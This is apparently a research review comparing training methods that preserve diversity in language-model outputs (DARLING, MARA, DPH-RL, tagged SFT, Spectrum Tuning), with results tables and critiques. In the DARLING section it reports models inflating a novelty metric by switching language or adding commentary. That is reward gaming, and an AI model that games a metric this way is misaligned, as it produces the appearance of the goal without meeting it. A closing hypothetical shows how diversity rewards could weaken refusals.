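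MARA's optimum evens out probability across complete texts, so an idea with 1,000 acceptable wordings still gets 100 times the probability of an idea with 10. MARA also can only give a bonus to answers the model samples. A correct method that makes up 1% of the model's answers appears in only about 8% of batches of eight, and it gets no bonus in the rest. So MARA does little for the rare solutions that RLVR tends to lose.

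GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved diversity without reducing quality on tasks with checkable answers, open-ended questions and molecular design. It worked with both forward and reverse KL.

Sinha and colleagues correct the drift that occurs during training rather than correcting the optimum. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the fraction of answers in its group that are the same. Suppose a model has to pick 1 or 2, either answer has a reward of 1, and six of eight answers are "1". Each "1" then gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each "2" gets 1/0.25, or 4. Without a KL penalty, training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward.

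That suits tasks in which wrong answers get a reward of exactly zero. With a graded reward, many poor answers can together get more probability than a few good ones. If two good answers get a reward of 1 each and a hundred poor ones get 0.1 each, the good ones together get only 17% of the probability.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid with several equally good targets. It reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 in two dimensions, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four. They also report less collapse in reasoning and molecular design. The method requires a program to check whether two outcomes are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for stories.

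### Rewarding answers that differ

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward variety directly in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to group those with the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is quality times diversity.

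Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". The push is an answer's reward minus the group's average:

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Push, quality alone | Push, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug pun | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Bug pun, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0 |
| A different joke | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
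| A weak joke | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

The pun no longer gains from being common, and the weak joke still loses probability.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 real user prompts. They compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO, a version of GRPO that favours unlikely answers, and Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), a 2025 variant of DPO. DivPO trains the model to prefer the most unusual of the high-quality answers over the least unusual answer.

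| | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 70B | Distinct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama assistant before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | not tested | not tested |
| GRPO favouring unlikely answers | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

(GPT-4o judged the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. NoveltyBench, a test of variety, supplied the counts of distinct answers.)

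DARLING did best on both measures at both sizes. But the starting models were already assistants, so the table doesn't show how much of a base model's variety DARLING would keep. The counts may also overstate DARLING's gain, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's. Some of the gain could come from learning to produce answers that this kind of classifier labels as different.

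In one printed example, a user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said no explanation was needed. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, its answers were more varied (Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again), but each included several lines of explanation.

The results depend on how the method measures difference. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of new four-word sequences, the 8B model's distinct answers fell to 3.59. In mathematics, the model inflated that count by switching language or commenting on how hard the problem was. The results also depend on whether GRPO divides each answer's training signal by the spread of rewards in its group, as it normally does. With that step kept, the model trained with DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

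The mathematics experiments are better evidence about base models, because they start from Qwen3 base models. These are the 4B model's averages over four competition sets:

| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

DARLING beat the base model at 128 attempts on all four sets. With the 14B model, its lead over GRPO was 1.9 percentage points at one attempt and 10.2 at 128. So a model can become more accurate on the first try and solve more problems in many tries. But the checker tested only final answers, so a lucky guess with odd reasoning counts as correct. Such a guess also looks different from the other answers, so part of the gain at 128 attempts may come from guessing.

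Several other papers use similar rewards. *DRA-GRPO* adjusts an answer's reward according to how many similar answers are in its group, and reports an average accuracy of 58.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses the product of quality and diversity as one of its baselines. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model under several role labels and rewards high-quality answers that differ between roles. Variety is optional, since a user who wants a single ordinary answer can leave out the role.

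### Rehearsing what the model could already do

Another option is to leave the reward alone and change the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found that models trained with the usual RLVR methods could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their method, DPH-RL, makes the model rehearse its old answers:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each problem several times. The software separates the problems it almost always solves from the rest.
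2. For each of these mastered problems, the model writes one more answer. The software stores it if it is correct and otherwise drops the problem or moves it to the other set.
3. During training, the model learns from rewards on the unmastered problems, with no KL penalty.
4. On the mastered problems there is no reward. A forward KL penalty keeps the stored answers probable.

Only the −ln P(y) term in forward KL depends on the new model, so step 4 is supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers. A second version uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL.

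Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to reverse KL and expect forward KL to preserve all of a model's solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute both ideas, since forward KL can also have an optimum in which one answer dominates. But they analyse a reward and a penalty applied to the same prompt. In DPH-RL, the mastered problems have only the penalty, so nothing pulls the model away from its old distribution of correct answers. If the starting model uses one method 15 times as often as another, about one stored answer in 16 uses the rarer method.

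The unmastered problems have no such protection. They include those that a base model solves only occasionally, where Zhou found the largest losses from RLVR. DPH-RL can help with these only if rehearsing easy problems also preserves methods that the hard ones need.

DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k in tests on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Li, Zhou and colleagues claim that it reduces the loss of pass@k relative to the base model, not that it eliminates the loss. *SAGE* (2026) is more sceptical about this family of methods, warning that weakening the KL anchor often destabilises training and can lower pass@1. That warning is a summary of earlier work, not a new test of DPH-RL.

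### A loss that favours rare tokens

Since temperature can't add breadth that training left out, Verine and colleagues change the loss for supervised training. The ordinary loss for a token is −ln Q, where Q is the model's probability for the token that comes next in the training text. One of their losses, c-Div, multiplies this by

Q^(1−α)

with α above 1. At α = 1.4, a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 1.3 and one with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 6.3, so the model learns more from what it finds surprising. An older method called GOLD corresponds to α = 0.5 and does the opposite.

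With the c-Div loss, a model with unlimited capacity and data would stop changing when its distribution Q is proportional to P^(1/α), which is the true distribution P at temperature α. The loss flattens the distribution of the training text, where nonsensical tokens hardly occur, whereas raising the temperature after training flattens the model's own distribution, which includes thousands of them.

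Real models fall well short of this ideal. Verine and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on stories. They also tested λ-PR, a loss that targets a chosen balance of precision and recall and excludes tokens the model already predicts well enough.

| Loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| GOLD | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| c-Div, α = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 |
| λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 |

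Here λ-PR raised recall with almost no loss of precision. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, however, precision fell from 77.4 to 59.9 while recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0.

The programming results are weaker than they look because recall is again pass@100 minus pass@1, so it can rise just because precision (pass@1) falls. With the OLMo model, c-Div raised recall from 36.6 to 46.1 but lowered precision from 42.0 to 30.1. Their sum, pass@100, fell from 78.6% to 76.2%, so the model solved slightly fewer problems in a hundred attempts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pass@100 rose from 47.8% to 51.6%, a real gain in coverage. Verine and colleagues also note that their losses can be less stable than the ordinary one.

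### Separating what to say from how to say it

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, trace the problem to the SFT data. Target answers show a model how to respond well, which developers want it to learn, but they also cover a narrow range of subjects, which it learns too. Springer and colleagues separate these two lessons:

1. During pretraining, short tags precede each passage and name its topic, people, actions, setting and so on. Another language model writes the tags, and the new model learns to predict both tags and text.
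2. During SFT, the model sees a prompt, tags for the target answer and then the answer. The software counts only its errors on the answer, so the model gets almost no direct training in which tags to choose.
3. In use, the model writes its own tags after the prompt and then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

When asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", a model trained with ordinary SFT wrote about a young girl called Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. A model trained with tags first wrote "LOCATION:Baghdad" and "ENTITY:Mir Hussein", then a story about a woman drawn to a shadowy figure. The second story was less coherent. It introduced the woman as Amira but then named the pair Mir Hussein and Abbey.

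The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch. They measured variety by having an AI judge label each story's genre, location, main character and five other features, then averaging the entropy of the labels.

| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the lost entropy that tags preserved | 73% | 56% | 85% |

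Springer and colleagues highlight the 85%, the best of the three figures. Accuracy was almost the same as after ordinary SFT. The largest model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4%, and scored 36.4% on GSM8K, compared with 35.4%.

A controlled experiment supports their explanation. They trained 2.5B models on about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied data produced more varied output. With tags, the variety of the output depended much less on the data. This fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that narrow SFT data causes much of the loss of breadth.

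The main practical drawback is that the tags must be included from pretraining. When a 1B model got them only in SFT, its entropy was 7.06, somewhat closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method. A developer with a finished base model therefore can't get the full effect by adding tags in SFT. Nobody has shown whether adding them in midtraining would be enough.

The tags also preserve only the choices they describe, and some of those choices should change. If a tag names the protein that sotorasib targets, a base model split between G12C and G12D would stay split, even though G12C is correct. Springer and colleagues recommend tags for things the prompt leaves open. This advice works for stories but is harder to apply to questions of fact.

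### Training a model to match distributions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models on tasks that have many right answers. The data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, poems in a set form and draws from random distributions. Each training example has a description of the task followed by several outputs in random order, and the loss covers only the outputs. In a fifth of the examples the description is missing, so the model has to infer the task from the outputs.

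This loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a survey question. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 2.00 bits. The model has only the description to go on for the first output, so it does best by covering the whole distribution. It can then adjust its later predictions to fit the earlier examples.

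Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, then tested them on tasks from sources excluded from training. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was mostly unchanged, rising in three comparisons and falling in two.

For individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, the loss was 1.36 for the tuned Gemma model, 1.50 for its base model and 4.10 for Google's instruction-tuned version. This means the models typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 26%, 22% and 2%, respectively. All three models picked the right answer in 40% to 43% of cases, so the instruction-tuned model's loss was higher because it gave far too little probability to the answers it didn't pick.

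The method also tends to increase the range of valid outputs, according to Sorensen and colleagues. They measured this on 22 tasks by counting the distinct valid answers among 100 samples, so repeated or invalid answers don't add to the count. However, they matched answers by exact wording, so two phrasings of the same idea count as two answers.

Spectrum Tuning replaces chat training rather than repairing it. The tuned model follows a format of descriptions and outputs and has not learned to be an assistant. It suits someone who would otherwise use a base model to simulate survey answers or generate varied data.

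### Which breadth survives, and whether the model still refuses

| Method | Largest language model tested | Breadth it aims to keep |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | 3B | Good answers that the model samples in training |
| DARLING | 70B | Answers with different meanings |
| DPH-RL | 32B | The starting model's answers to problems it has mastered |
| Recall-oriented losses | 8B | Rare texts in the fine-tuning data |
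| SFT with tags | 2.5B | The subjects and settings of the pretraining text |
| Spectrum Tuning | 14B | The distribution that a task calls for |

Only SFT with tags is designed to preserve the base model's distribution, and only for the features that the tags describe. None of these results shows that a method preserves the whole distribution. One suitable test would be to measure how well the trained model still predicts ordinary news, fiction and scientific text. RLHF models did worse than their base models on this test.

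The main experiments also don't measure refusals or harmful output, and a reward for variety could weaken refusals. Suppose a model answers a harmful request eight times, with seven refusals of quality 0.9 and one harmful answer of quality 0.3. DARLING multiplies each answer's quality by the fraction of the other answers that differ from it. Each refusal differs from only one of the other seven, so it scores 0.13, while the harmful answer differs from all seven and scores 0.30. Training would make the harmful answer more likely, even though the quality score correctly ranks it far below the refusals. The same can happen with a factual question that has one right answer, unless wrong answers get quality scores close to zero.

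MARA avoids this case if the harmful answer scores below the threshold, because the answer then gets no bonus. If the reward model wrongly scores it above the threshold, MARA makes it as likely as a refusal. DPH-RL could in principle treat refusals as mastered answers and rehearse them. SFT with tags has a less obvious problem, because it deliberately keeps the choice of what to say close to the base model's, and whether to refuse is partly such a choice.

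Springer and colleagues compared released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger base models told more varied stories, while larger post-trained models told less varied ones. A method that works at 2.5 billion parameters therefore still needs testing on larger models, where the loss of variety is greatest. DARLING has had the largest test, but it was on an assistant and used a classifier closely related to the benchmark's. Several other groups have found similar rewards useful, but they tested their own versions and didn't repeat DARLING's experiments.
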